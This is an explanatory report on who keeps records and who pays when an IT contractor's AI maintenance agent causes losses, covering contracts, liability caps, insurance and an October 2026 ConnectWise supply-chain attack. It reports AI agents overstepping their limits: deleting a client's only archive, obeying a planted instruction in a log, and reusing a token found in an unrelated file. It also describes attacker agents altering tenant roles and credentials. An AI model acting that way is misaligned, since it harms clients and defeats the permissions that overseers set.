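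An ordinary maintenance agent probably falls outside them. The closest item on the list is AI that serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. According to the act's introduction, this covers systems that directly protect equipment or people, such as fire alarm controls in a data centre, but not components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that clears disks does not directly protect equipment or people. A contractor could still come under the act in other, less obvious ways. For example, the rules on managing workers might apply if its sorting agent assigned tickets to technicians according to their past behaviour.

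Even for a high-risk system, the act would not give the hospital the record it needs. The act describes the purposes that logs must serve, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields they must contain. It also doesn't entitle a contractor's client to a copy. For most maintenance work, the contract has to specify which fields are logged and whether the client gets a copy.

### Who should keep the records

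The hospital has good reason to want its own copy of the logs, because the contractor may be at fault for a loss, and logs that only the contractor has held will be less convincing in court. The contractor could also go out of business or lose its logs in the same attack. But it can't open its system to the hospital, because the system also contains 199 other clients' tickets, server names and faults. AI vendors commonly delete business customers' prompts and replies within about a month, and some will agree to keep none, which protects privacy and leaves less for a thief to take.

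GAO noted in its 2022 report that contracts can prevent service providers from sharing what they know about an incident. President Biden's order of May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021) sought contract terms that would require federal service providers to share this information and cooperate with investigations. A private client has to negotiate such terms itself.

The hospital's contract could require the contractor to send each structured record and its fingerprint, within five minutes, to storage that the hospital controls. The contractor could add records there but not change or delete them. Each client should have a separate hash chain, because if all 200 shared one, the hospital would need to see other clients' entries to recalculate the fingerprints.

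The contractor should also save the prompts, replies and command output as they pass through its software, rather than rely on the AI vendor to have them later. Most of this text may be best stored at the hospital, because it largely came from there and storing it there would expose little new information. The contractor may object that the prompts also reveal how it built its agents. It could encrypt that part and leave the key with an independent party, who would release it only after an incident.

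Eighteen months seems a sensible minimum for the structured records, given how long some break-ins go unnoticed. The full text is more sensitive, so a year might be enough. If either side reports an incident, both should stop deleting anything related to it, and the contractor should ask the AI vendor within a day to do the same, because the vendor's copy is the only one that neither the hospital nor the contractor could have altered. A hospital that would rather the vendor kept no patient data could propose that the vendor store only a fingerprint of each prompt and reply. The vendor could use these fingerprints later to confirm that the contractor's copy was genuine.

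Some evidence will always concern several clients. If the same version of the agent deleted archives at 60 clients, the hospital would want to know when the contractor first learned of the problem, and the answer might be in another client's ticket. The contract could let an independent examiner read the shared records and report only what is relevant to the hospital's loss.

A dental practice with six computers is unlikely to negotiate any of this or to have anyone who can read the records. It could pay a separate company to store its copy, but then one more company would hold its data. A more realistic solution is for contractors to offer the same terms to every client, which would also save them from maintaining 200 different arrangements.

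## Who pays when a contractor's agent causes a loss

Suppose the records show that the contractor's agent deleted the hospital's archive by mistake. The hospital's database later crashes, and the missing archive costs the hospital $2 million. The amount it can recover will depend mostly on its contract with the contractor, which may limit the claim to a small part of the loss. Even if it doesn't, the contractor may not have the money to pay.

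### Tracing a program's act to a firm

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that this relationship requires consent, duties of loyalty and a shared understanding between two legal persons, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing rules. A court would therefore have to trace the deletion to a person or a firm.

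The hospital's simplest claim is under its contract with the contractor. The contractor promised to maintain the servers, usually with reasonable skill and care, and it generally can't escape that promise by handing the work to a subcontractor or a program. The hospital has to show that the work fell below the promised standard, but not whether the technician, the model or the agent product was at fault.

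People who sue someone they have no contract with usually have to prove negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the UK test, which requires that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm and loss. A patient who was harmed because the wards lost their records might sue the contractor for negligence. The hospital could also sue the AI vendor for negligence, but the vendor may owe no duty to an organization it has never dealt with, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

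Some outsiders have got past the early stages of such a claim. In March 2026, a US judge allowed students and teachers to sue the contractor Movate for negligence over a 2024 data breach at PowerSchool, a school software supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). The breach exposed information about nearly 50 million people. The judge also let some school districts' claims go ahead, but decided only that the claims were good enough to continue.

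An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the technician wrote the agent's instructions carelessly, the contractor is liable. The case is harder if the technician took reasonable care and the model still deleted the archive, because then no employee did anything wrong.

### Employee, tool or hazard

One answer is to treat the agent as if it were an employee. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who proposed this analogy in 2020. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for a similar result on different grounds. They want courts to judge AI by objective standards, because a rule that depends on intention might excuse everyone who uses a program without intentions. In the hospital's case, the court would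 ask whether a competent technician would have deleted the only copy of a database's transaction logs. A competent technician would not have, so the contractor would be liable, and nobody would have to explain what happened inside the model.

Critics object that it is unclear who the employer is. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the user and the companies that train, host and build an agent all shape its behaviour, while agency law assumes one principal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Christina Lee calls the developers "shadow principals", whose influence persists after the sale but has no clear place in agency law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of managing an agent, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software this fast and hard to interpret.

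These are good reasons not to take the analogy literally, but they matter less for the hospital's claim. The contractor chose the agent, gave it a job and connected it to the server, which is close to what an employer does. The contractor can also respond to the threat of paying damages, even if the software can't.

A second group of scholars would judge how careful the person or firm using the agent was. That judgment depends largely on what the user could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to send an email. That person can foresee that the agent will write the text and press "send", but perhaps not much more. According to the paper, more harms will become foreseeable as people learn what agents do wrong. A contractor might have said in 2023 that it had no idea an agent would delete a database, but that claim is hard to believe after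 the widely reported deletions of 2025 and 2026. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

The court would then ask which precautions the contractor took. The hospital would have a strong case if the contractor had let the agent delete anything on a live database server, with no limit on folders and no check for another copy. The hospital would bear the loss if the contractor had taken every sensible precaution and the agent had still destroyed the archive.

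Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was, so the hospital would have an easier claim. *Acting with AI* (2026) names David Vladeck and Morgan as scholars who favour this approach for AI. The hospital would still have to work out whom to sue. A claim against the vendor for a defective product would face several obstacles. *Operational Agency* notes that US courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product, and there may be no defect if the model usually gets such jobs right.

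*Acting with AI* proposes applying product liability to agents that work like simple tools and fail because of a defect. Where a person and an agent had worked together for longer, courts would examine control and planning. In one of the paper's cases, the developer is liable because the agent's planning made the arrangement resemble hiring an independent contractor. The disk-clearing agent also planned its own steps, but the technician had written its instructions and chosen its tools, so that case could go either way. The paper accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is no evidence of how the person and the agent interacted. A hospital whose contractor had kept no prompts would lack that evidence.

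| | Agent's mistake | Planted instruction | Stolen secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent like an employee | Contractor pays, because a competent technician would have kept the archive | Contractor pays, because a competent technician would not obey a sentence in a log | No help, because the agent did nothing |
| Judge the user's care | Contractor pays if it left out reasonable precautions | Same, and this kind of attack is well known | Contractor pays if it guarded the secret badly |
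| Strict liability for AI | Contractor or AI vendor pays, depending on the rule | Same, though either may blame the attacker | Probably no help, because no AI caused the loss |

*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that making the human principal pay doesn't lead to better precautions when the harm was impracticable to prevent. But a contractor that must pay for unpreventable errors still has a reason to use agents less, or only on jobs where errors cause small losses. The paper proposes giving an agent its own limited-liability company, which could owe damages. The hospital could then recover no more than the company's assets and insurance would cover.

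The employee analogy seems best for maintenance work. A client that hires a contractor to clear its disks should get the same standard of work whether a technician or a program does it, and courts already know how to judge what a competent technician would have done. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue more generally that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people and firms without making the system a legal person.

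All of these theories decide whether someone is liable. Between two companies with a contract, the amount usually depends on the contract.

### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* describes the usual terms. The contract caps each side's liability for the other's direct losses, generally at a multiple of the fees, and sets a much higher cap for breaches of data security and privacy. Neither side normally pays for indirect losses, which may include sales the client lost while its systems were down. Each side also gives indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims by outsiders, such as a patient whose records leaked. Contracts often remove the limits for deliberate wrongdoing and for gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake.

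It isn't obvious which cap applies to the deleted archive. Loeb & Loeb warn clients that if a security contractor's poor work leads to a data breach, the lower cap for poor service may apply. The hospital could have the same problem. The higher, data-security cap would probably apply if a thief used the contractor's secret, but an agent's mistake might count only as bad maintenance. The contractor, which holds most of the evidence about the cause, would have a financial reason to call the deletion a mistake.

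Agents also weaken the case for basing a liability cap on fees. A contractor could survive paying back a year's fees to one client, but perhaps not to the dozens that an agent's mistake can affect. Mayer Brown observes that fees may be modest compared with the harm from agents "acting at speed and scale", and that neither side can model the risk well. The firm expects that arguments over liability may determine the structure of the whole deal until the market settles on standard terms.

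Older indemnities may also leave gaps. Many protect the client if a third party claims that the software infringes a patent or copyright, but not necessarily if the claim is that an agent's decision broke the law or that the agent mishandled personal data.

### Buying a tool or buying a service

A company that buys an agent as a tool gets much weaker promises than one that buys a service performed with an agent. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) reports that vendors still sell most ready-made agents on standard software subscription terms. Under these terms, the vendor promises that the software will be available but promises little about whether its work will be right. The vendor could therefore keep all its promises even if the agent deleted an archive.

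Faegre Drinker suggests that the vendor run the agent itself and sell the finished work. The vendor would then be responsible for quality, as an outsourcing firm is for its staff's work. It should disclose that it uses agents, get the customer's approval for each function, and accept measurable targets for accuracy and speed.

The hospital already has the better kind of contract because it buys a service, but its contractor bought the agent as a tool. The contractor promises finished work to 200 clients, while the AI vendor promises it almost nothing about that work. According to Faegre Drinker, most generative AI agreements disclaim all liability for the accuracy and use of the output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have also capped most remaining claims at about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a contractor that pays its vendor $60,000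 a year could recover at most $60,000, however many archives the agent deleted. It would more likely recover nothing, because its only complaint would be that the output was wrong, which the disclaimer covers.

Mayer Brown describes AI providers' indemnities as narrow and heavily conditioned, and advises the parties to decide who will bear or insure the losses they don't cover. Some contractors try to avoid bearing these losses by passing the vendor's terms on to their clients. Loeb & Loeb tells clients to be wary of this, because they hired the contractor to take responsibility for the whole solution. The firm adds that clients expect contractors who bring AI into security work to check its output and accept more liability.

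### Fifty clients and $100 million

Suppose one error by the agent costs 50 of the contractor's 200 clients $2 million each. Each client pays the contractor $120,000 a year, and each contract caps its liability at one year's fee. The contractor's insurance pays at most $5 million for the whole event.

```
Clients' losses         50 × $2,000,000  =  $100,000,000
Contractor owes         50 × $120,000    =    $6,000,000
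Insurer pays                                  $5,000,000
Contractor pays itself                        $1,000,000
Clients bear                                 $94,000,000
```

Each client gets $120,000, or 6% of its loss. The contractor, which has annual revenue of $24 million, pays $1 million and probably survives. The exclusion of indirect losses doesn't change these amounts as long as each client has at least $120,000 in direct losses, because the cap already limits each client to that sum.

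Now suppose a court finds the contractor grossly negligent because its technicians had reported a month earlier that the agent was deleting transaction logs, and the contractor let it keep running. If the contracts remove the cap for gross negligence, the contractor owes the full $100 million. It may owe the full amount even if the contracts don't mention gross negligence, because many US states don't let a company disclaim liability for it, according to Harvey, Parks and colleagues (2025) in *Technology and Outsourcing 2025*. State laws vary, and ACC Docket's *Limitation-of-Liability Clauses in Commercial Contracting*, written for company lawyers, advises firms that want a cap to cover gross negligence to choose the law of a state that may permit it. The law firm Wilson Elser reports that California's Supreme Court has ruled that no cap applies to intentional wrongs, after an earlier, similar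 ruling on gross negligence.

The contractor doesn't have $100 million. Assume it could raise $8 million by selling everything it owns. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses involving AI, so the table shows what happens with and without the contractor's insurance.

| | Caps apply | Caps apply, no insurance for AI | Gross negligence | Gross negligence, no insurance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
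| Contractor owes | $6 million | $6 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Insurer pays | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Contractor pays itself | $1 million | $6 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Clients bear | $94 million | $94 million | $87 million | $92 million |
| Average payment to each client | $120,000 | $120,000 | $260,000 | $160,000 |

A finding of gross negligence therefore multiplies what the contractor owes by almost 17 but only about doubles what the clients receive. It also puts the contractor out of business, so the other 150 clients have to find a new one at short notice.

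The finding is worth far more to a client that is the only one with a loss. If the agent had made the error only at the hospital, the contractor and its insurer could have paid the whole $2 million. The threat of such a finding can also push a contractor to settle. But when many clients have losses at the same time, better contract terms can't help them much unless someone with more money guarantees the contractor's obligations.

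### Who paid after SolarWinds and Kaseya

Most victims of the SolarWinds and Kaseya attacks seem to have paid for their own recovery, with help from their insurers. In January 2021, the risk analysts BitSight and Kovrr estimated that the SolarWinds attack would cost insurers about $90 million, mainly for investigating and responding to it.

SolarWinds paid for its own investigation. Its insurers later funded a $26 million settlement with shareholders, who had sued because the share price fell. Customers had to seek compensation elsewhere.

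The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack, but allowed fraud claims about a security statement on its website to continue. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025. An SEC victory would not have compensated customers, because the case was about investors.

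Four victims of the same intruders, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, agreed in October 2024 to pay the SEC a total of about $7 million to settle charges that they had played down the break-ins, while SolarWinds paid the SEC nothing.

After the 2021 ransomware attack, Kaseya offered financial help to contractors. Almost three weeks after the attack, it obtained a key that unlocked the encrypted files and gave it to victims. By then, many businesses had rebuilt their systems or lost weeks of trade. No public judgment seems to have made Kaseya or any of the contractors compensate the roughly 1,500 downstream businesses.

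In May 2024, a US court ordered one of the attackers, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, to pay over $16 million in compensation and sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. The order covers more than 2,500 attacks with REvil's ransomware, so even if he pays, the compensation averages about $6,400 per attack.

### Clorox v. Cognizant

Two US lawsuits are testing whether a client can recover more than a liability cap allows. Both concern an outside firm that had trusted access and allegedly used it carelessly, though neither involves an AI agent.

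In 2013, Clorox hired Cognizant to run the service desk that helps its employees with passwords. In 2023, someone phoned the desk pretending to be an employee. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes Clorox's claim that Cognizant "handed the credentials right over". Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including about $50 million for repairs. It sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*.

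Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It could also point to the contract, which capped damages and excluded indirect losses, but with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that the California court refused to strike out the $380 million claim at an early stage. The court regarded resetting passwords and second sign-in checks as critical security functions rather than minor administrative work.

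*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the judge had dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the case continue. Clorox still has to prove its allegations, and no later ruling or settlement seems to be public as of early December 2026.

Contractors' AI agents now reset passwords. If an agent reset a password for an impostor without checking who was asking, the contractor could hardly argue that the work was too routine to matter. The client might also argue that letting an agent reset passwords without a reliable identity check was gross negligence. The contractor would answer that its agent had followed the procedure in thousands of other cases, so this failure looks more like an ordinary mistake.

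### Delta v. CrowdStrike

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October.

Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. Delta says that CrowdStrike hardly tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. Ellerbe also allowed a claim of computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that she rejected the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the companies signed their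 contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

CrowdStrike relies on that contract, which limits its liability and excludes indirect losses. Its lawyer expects any damages to stay in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. CrowdStrike also invokes Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using negligence law to recover financial losses its contract already addresses. Delta's general arguments against applying the rule did not persuade Ellerbe, so Delta may depend heavily on proving gross negligence or trespass. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help.

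CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to 30 April that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. There seems to have been no judgment or settlement since. Other customers have done better out of court, though perhaps not by much. CrowdStrike had offered some of them settlements that it called immaterial in total and its insurers would cover in full.

A federal court dismissed airline passengers' lawsuit against CrowdStrike in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. The trial judge relied on a law specific to airlines, so the result is little guide to whether a hospital's patients could sue its contractor.

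The trespass claim could matter for agents that go beyond their permissions. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token it had found in an unrelated file. If a contractor's agent did this to reach a server that the hospital had never opened to it, the access would be unauthorized. But Ellerbe allowed Delta's claim because Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike acted knowingly, and the contractor might not have known what its agent was doing. Ayres and Balkin worry about this gap. To close it, a court could ask whether the contractor should have known.

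### What EU law does for individuals

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove. Manufacturers can't use a contract to avoid this liability.

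If a defective agent wiped a European hospital's medication records and a patient received the wrong dose, the patient could claim against the agent's manufacturer. The manufacturer would usually be the company that sells the agent, but it might be the contractor if the contractor built it. The directive also covers recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work, such as family photos.

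The directive doesn't cover the hospital's own $2 million loss. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. A database's transaction logs are professional data. The hospital would have to rely on its contract and on national law.

Another proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the hospital a little. It would have covered companies as well as individuals when they claimed outside a contract, and in some cases it would have let a court presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. But it would still have required fault and would not have removed the cap in the hospital's contract. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

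### Insurance that leaves AI out

In the capped example, the contractor's $5 million of insurance paid most of what the clients received, so an exclusion for AI would shift a large cost to the contractor. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage. Claims over a contractor's bad work more often fall under professional liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for those policies, which would rule out any claim arising from the use of AI.

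In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. It is unclear how many contractors' policies now include one. Insurers have good reason to want these exclusions, because they can pay for one large mistake, but a faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

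Some insurers sell separate cover for AI instead. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected, and the start-up AIUC combines insurance for agents with an audit of their safeguards. A contractor should check what triggers a payment. If a policy pays only when an agent's accuracy falls below an agreed level, it may not cover losses from an agent that has always deleted the wrong files in one job out of a thousand.

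Cover under existing policies is also uncertain. Cognizant, which has revenue of more than $5 billion a quarter, warns investors in its quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026) that its liability caps may not hold in every case, and that its insurance may be too small or an insurer may refuse to pay. A contractor with 15 technicians should worry about these risks too.

The hospital can also insure itself, which may be its most reliable source of money. It knows better than the contractor what an hour without its database costs, and the cap in their contract doesn't apply to the hospital's own policy. But the policy needs to cover a supplier's mistakes as well as attacks, and the hospital may have to fight for payment. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer refuses to pay for the 2024 outage, arguing that others have already compensated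 the airline in full. Southwest Airlines spent years in court over a 2016 computer failure that affected about 475,000 customers. Its insurer, which covered only losses above $50 million, argued that Southwest's losses had not reached that level. A court sided with Southwest in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*.

### Shared responsibility or the operator's bill

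Contractors argue that clients should share the loss. The hospital approved a permission that let the agent delete files, and it may have kept no separate backup of its archive. The AI vendor can change the model in ways that the contractor can't inspect. Mayer Brown reports that firms installing agents for clients resist guaranteeing tools they don't control, and want relief if the client insisted on a particular AI provider. Contractors can also argue that a fee of $120,000 a year can't pay for the technicians and $2 million of protection for every client.

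In negligence cases, many US courts reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault, and in many states a claimant who was mostly at fault gets nothing. A hospital without a backup might therefore recover nothing in those states if a jury found it mostly responsible for its loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies how mock jurors respond to such "liability cliffs" when an AI system was involved.

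Clients reply that the contractor made nearly all the important decisions. It chose the agent, wrote the instruction, decided not to wake anyone and kept the savings on labour. A dental practice can't inspect a model or judge whether "files.delete" is too broad, which is why it hired a contractor. Business of Tech, a news site for contractors, largely agrees. It argues that a contractor becomes the "operator of record" when an agent acts under an identity the contractor set up or governs. The site predicts that by the end of 2027, a well-publicised incident affecting many clients will lead contracts to require lists of agents, documented limits on their permissions and measured recovery targets.

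The clients' argument that the contractor should be responsible first is the stronger one. The contractor is the only party that deals with both the client and the AI vendor, and it can prevent most of these errors more cheaply than anyone else. Its share of the loss should be smaller when the client really made the decision, for example by refusing to pay for a backup the contractor had recommended in writing. Approving a permission the contractor asked for shouldn't reduce that share much.

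But the contractors are right about the price. A rule that makes a contractor pay $100 million would be useless to clients if the contractor has only $13 million, including insurance. The contractor can do more by limiting how many clients one error can reach. With a shared limit of five deletions across all clients, for example, clients would lose $10 million instead of $100 million. The contractor and its insurer could then pay for the whole loss, though this would still take most of what the contractor owns. Clients negotiating a contract should therefore ask for that limit as well as a higher liability cap, and ask to see the insurance policy.

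## ConnectWise, October 2026

In October 2026, intruders took over application identities belonging to ConnectWise, which supplies software to contractors, and tried to use them to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants. Contractors had installed ConnectWise's backup product for their clients, much as they had installed Kaseya's tool before the 2021 attack. The intruders got in through the standing access that clients had given the backup product. They used their own AI agents, and there is no sign that a contractor's agent was involved.

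The product, Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick), copies a client's email, files, Teams data and directory (the list of users, groups and applications) and can restore them after a loss, so it needs broad read and write access. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) quotes Microsoft's assessment that the intruders probably abused permissions that clients had already granted, including one that lets a program change the directory. Like the hospital's maintenance program, Cloud Backup was one application shared across many tenants.

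### From one tenant to thousands

The earliest known misuse took about five minutes. At 03:44 UTC on 15 October, a related ConnectWise application, Cloud Management for Microsoft Teams, gave itself the Global Administrator role in one client's tenant. A script then added secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications there. One was a tool contractors use to manage clients, and the other belonged to Huntress, a security firm that works with contractors. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) takes these details from Huntress's first report.

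At 06:13, a computer at a commercial hosting company began requesting access tokens as Cloud Backup. Cloud Backup's real traffic came from inside Microsoft's cloud. The computer moved to a new tenant every few seconds, as if a script were working through a list, and continued until 08:34. Another batch of attempts that day targeted 16 organizations concerned with policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Most did not use ConnectWise products, and these attempts failed.

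ConnectWise first noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, according to *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (Coker, 2026), though *ConnectWise breach* (McCallion, 2026) gives 16 October. By that evening, Huntress had confirmed sign-ins at 162 tenants. On 17 October, ConnectWise found that someone had got into the identities behind Cloud Backup. It suspended that service and two others, SaaS Security and Cloud Management, and revoked the certificates that the applications used to sign in. The wave that Huntress first reported had ended two days before ConnectWise took these steps. Someone later tried the credentials again and failed, ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, said in *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026).

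Raissipour also said that ConnectWise had suspended the other two services only as a precaution and had seen no activity there. That is hard to reconcile with a Cloud Management application making itself an administrator at 03:44. Microsoft later reported that the intruders had controlled several ConnectWise applications. ConnectWise probably didn't know the extent of the intrusion when Raissipour made the statement.

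On 21 October, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attacks on Storm-0940, its name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. Microsoft made the link because network addresses that ConnectWise had published matched those in its own investigation, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). Anyone can rent a server from a hosting company, so a shared address isn't proof. But the address had also been used to guess passwords at four law firms on 13 and 14 October, which fits the group's habits, and Microsoft may have evidence it hasn't published.

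The misuse at 03:44 is harder to attribute, because the log has no source address for it and Huntress did not link it to the same operator. Still, one group seems more likely than two choosing the same supplier on the same morning by chance. It also still seems unclear how the intruders first got ConnectWise's credential.

### Why nobody had to sign in

A backup has to run when nobody is at work, so Cloud Backup had application permissions and signed in as itself. It used a client assertion, a short statement of identity that a program signs with a secret key. Microsoft's sign-in service checks the signature and issues a token for any tenant that has approved the application. To enter another such tenant, the program only has to name it in a new request.

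Anyone who can produce valid assertions can do the same. No user signs in, so they don't need a password or a code sent to a phone. The client can't replace the credential, because ConnectWise holds it. The attempts on organizations without Cloud Backup failed because those tenants had no service principal for it.

ConnectWise could block its stolen credential everywhere by revoking the certificates, but this would not remove any access the intruders had since created for themselves. Microsoft saw them try to add credentials to Cloud Backup's service principals inside clients' tenants. Such a credential is stored in the client's copy of the application, so replacing ConnectWise's certificate may not remove it. The added credential stops working if the client disables the application, but could work again when the client re-enables it to resume backups.

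A secret added to another application is worse, because it still works if the client deletes Cloud Backup. The SolarWinds intruders relied on such secrets in 2020. At 03:44, whoever was in control chose a management tool and a security product, which often have broad access of their own. IntelFusions warns that a secret on a contractor's management tool could give access to the contractor's other clients.

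### What the attackers' agents did

Microsoft identified the intruders' tool as ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration tests, which are break-in attempts an organization orders to find its own weaknesses. ARTEX divides the work among several agents, can use almost any AI model and needs little human direction. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of misuse, but copies still circulate, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named five more groups that abused it.

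How much the agents contributed is uncertain. An ordinary script can request tokens for a list of tenants. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which Huntress considers consistent with Microsoft's account. An agent would be more useful after the sign-in, when someone has to work out what a tenant contains and which of its applications to add a new secret to.

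Microsoft reports that the agents reached that stage in some tenants, where they explored the directory and changed application credentials, groups and privileged roles. It did not say how many tenants, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether agents have removed the limit that the need for skilled labour may have put on the SolarWinds intruders.

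### Attempts, sign-ins and break-ins

Microsoft reported that the group tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) points out that Microsoft did not disclose how many the group entered. The FBI wrote on 13 November that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, but that number probably comes from Microsoft's report, so it isn't separate evidence of 2,250 break-ins.

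Huntress reviewed the logs of more than 10,000 tenants that had ConnectWise applications. It found sign-in activity from the intruders' servers in more than 1,000 tenants, and in more than 300 the sign-in appeared to succeed. Jonathan Semon of Huntress cautioned that some of the 300 didn't have the application, so a "success" did not always mean access. Huntress can't see other security firms' customers, so the worldwide total could be higher. A few hundred seems a reasonable minimum for the number of tenants the intruders got into, though they may have taken nothing from many of them.

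Microsoft put the rate at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. The wave that Huntress saw on 15 October lasted 141 minutes, so one attempt on each of 2,250 tenants would average only about 16 per minute. The intruders may have made many attempts on each tenant, or 2,900 may have been a brief peak.

Another reason for caution about the 2,900 is that Kapko gives the same figure for a separate campaign. Over the four days to 14 October, Storm-0940 had tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organizations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and, according to Kapko, a peak of 2,900 per minute. The two campaigns could have had the same rate, but somebody may also have carried the number over from one to the other. The password guessing failed, and its totals don't show how many of ConnectWise's users the group reached.

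### Searching each tenant

Contractors heard about the attack mainly from ConnectWise and Huntress. Raissipour emailed the contractors personally, and ConnectWise ran online sessions every two hours, day and night, on how to search a tenant. The contractors had to search the tenants themselves and tell their clients what they found. Raissipour acknowledged that cutting off the stolen credential "does not mean partners are safe", because the intruders could have created other ways in.

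In a search, the contractor looked in the sign-in log for Cloud Backup connecting from an unfamiliar address. It checked whether any ConnectWise application held an administrator role, then checked every application in the tenant for secrets or certificates added since 13 October. Huntress advised contractors to disable Cloud Backup but not delete it, because deletion also removes the client's consent.

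Burke (2026) reports in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* that Progressive Computing, a contractor in Yonkers, New York, established within a few hours that the attack had not affected its clients. One client had a SkyKick product, but it was a different application and was already disabled. In 2021, the attack through Kaseya had hit all 80 of the firm's customers. Robert Cioffi, the firm's co-founder, thought some contractors might not know that the 2026 attack had reached them.

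ConnectWise began restoring services in stages on about 21 October. In the meantime, clients could not use their existing backup archives. ConnectWise found no evidence that anyone had accessed those archives, which it encrypts and stores separately. To resume the service, contractors had to grant access again in each tenant, which took 5 to 10 minutes per tenant, Raissipour told Burke (2026, *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*). A contractor with 200 clients would need 17 to 33 hours for this, in addition to the time spent searching.

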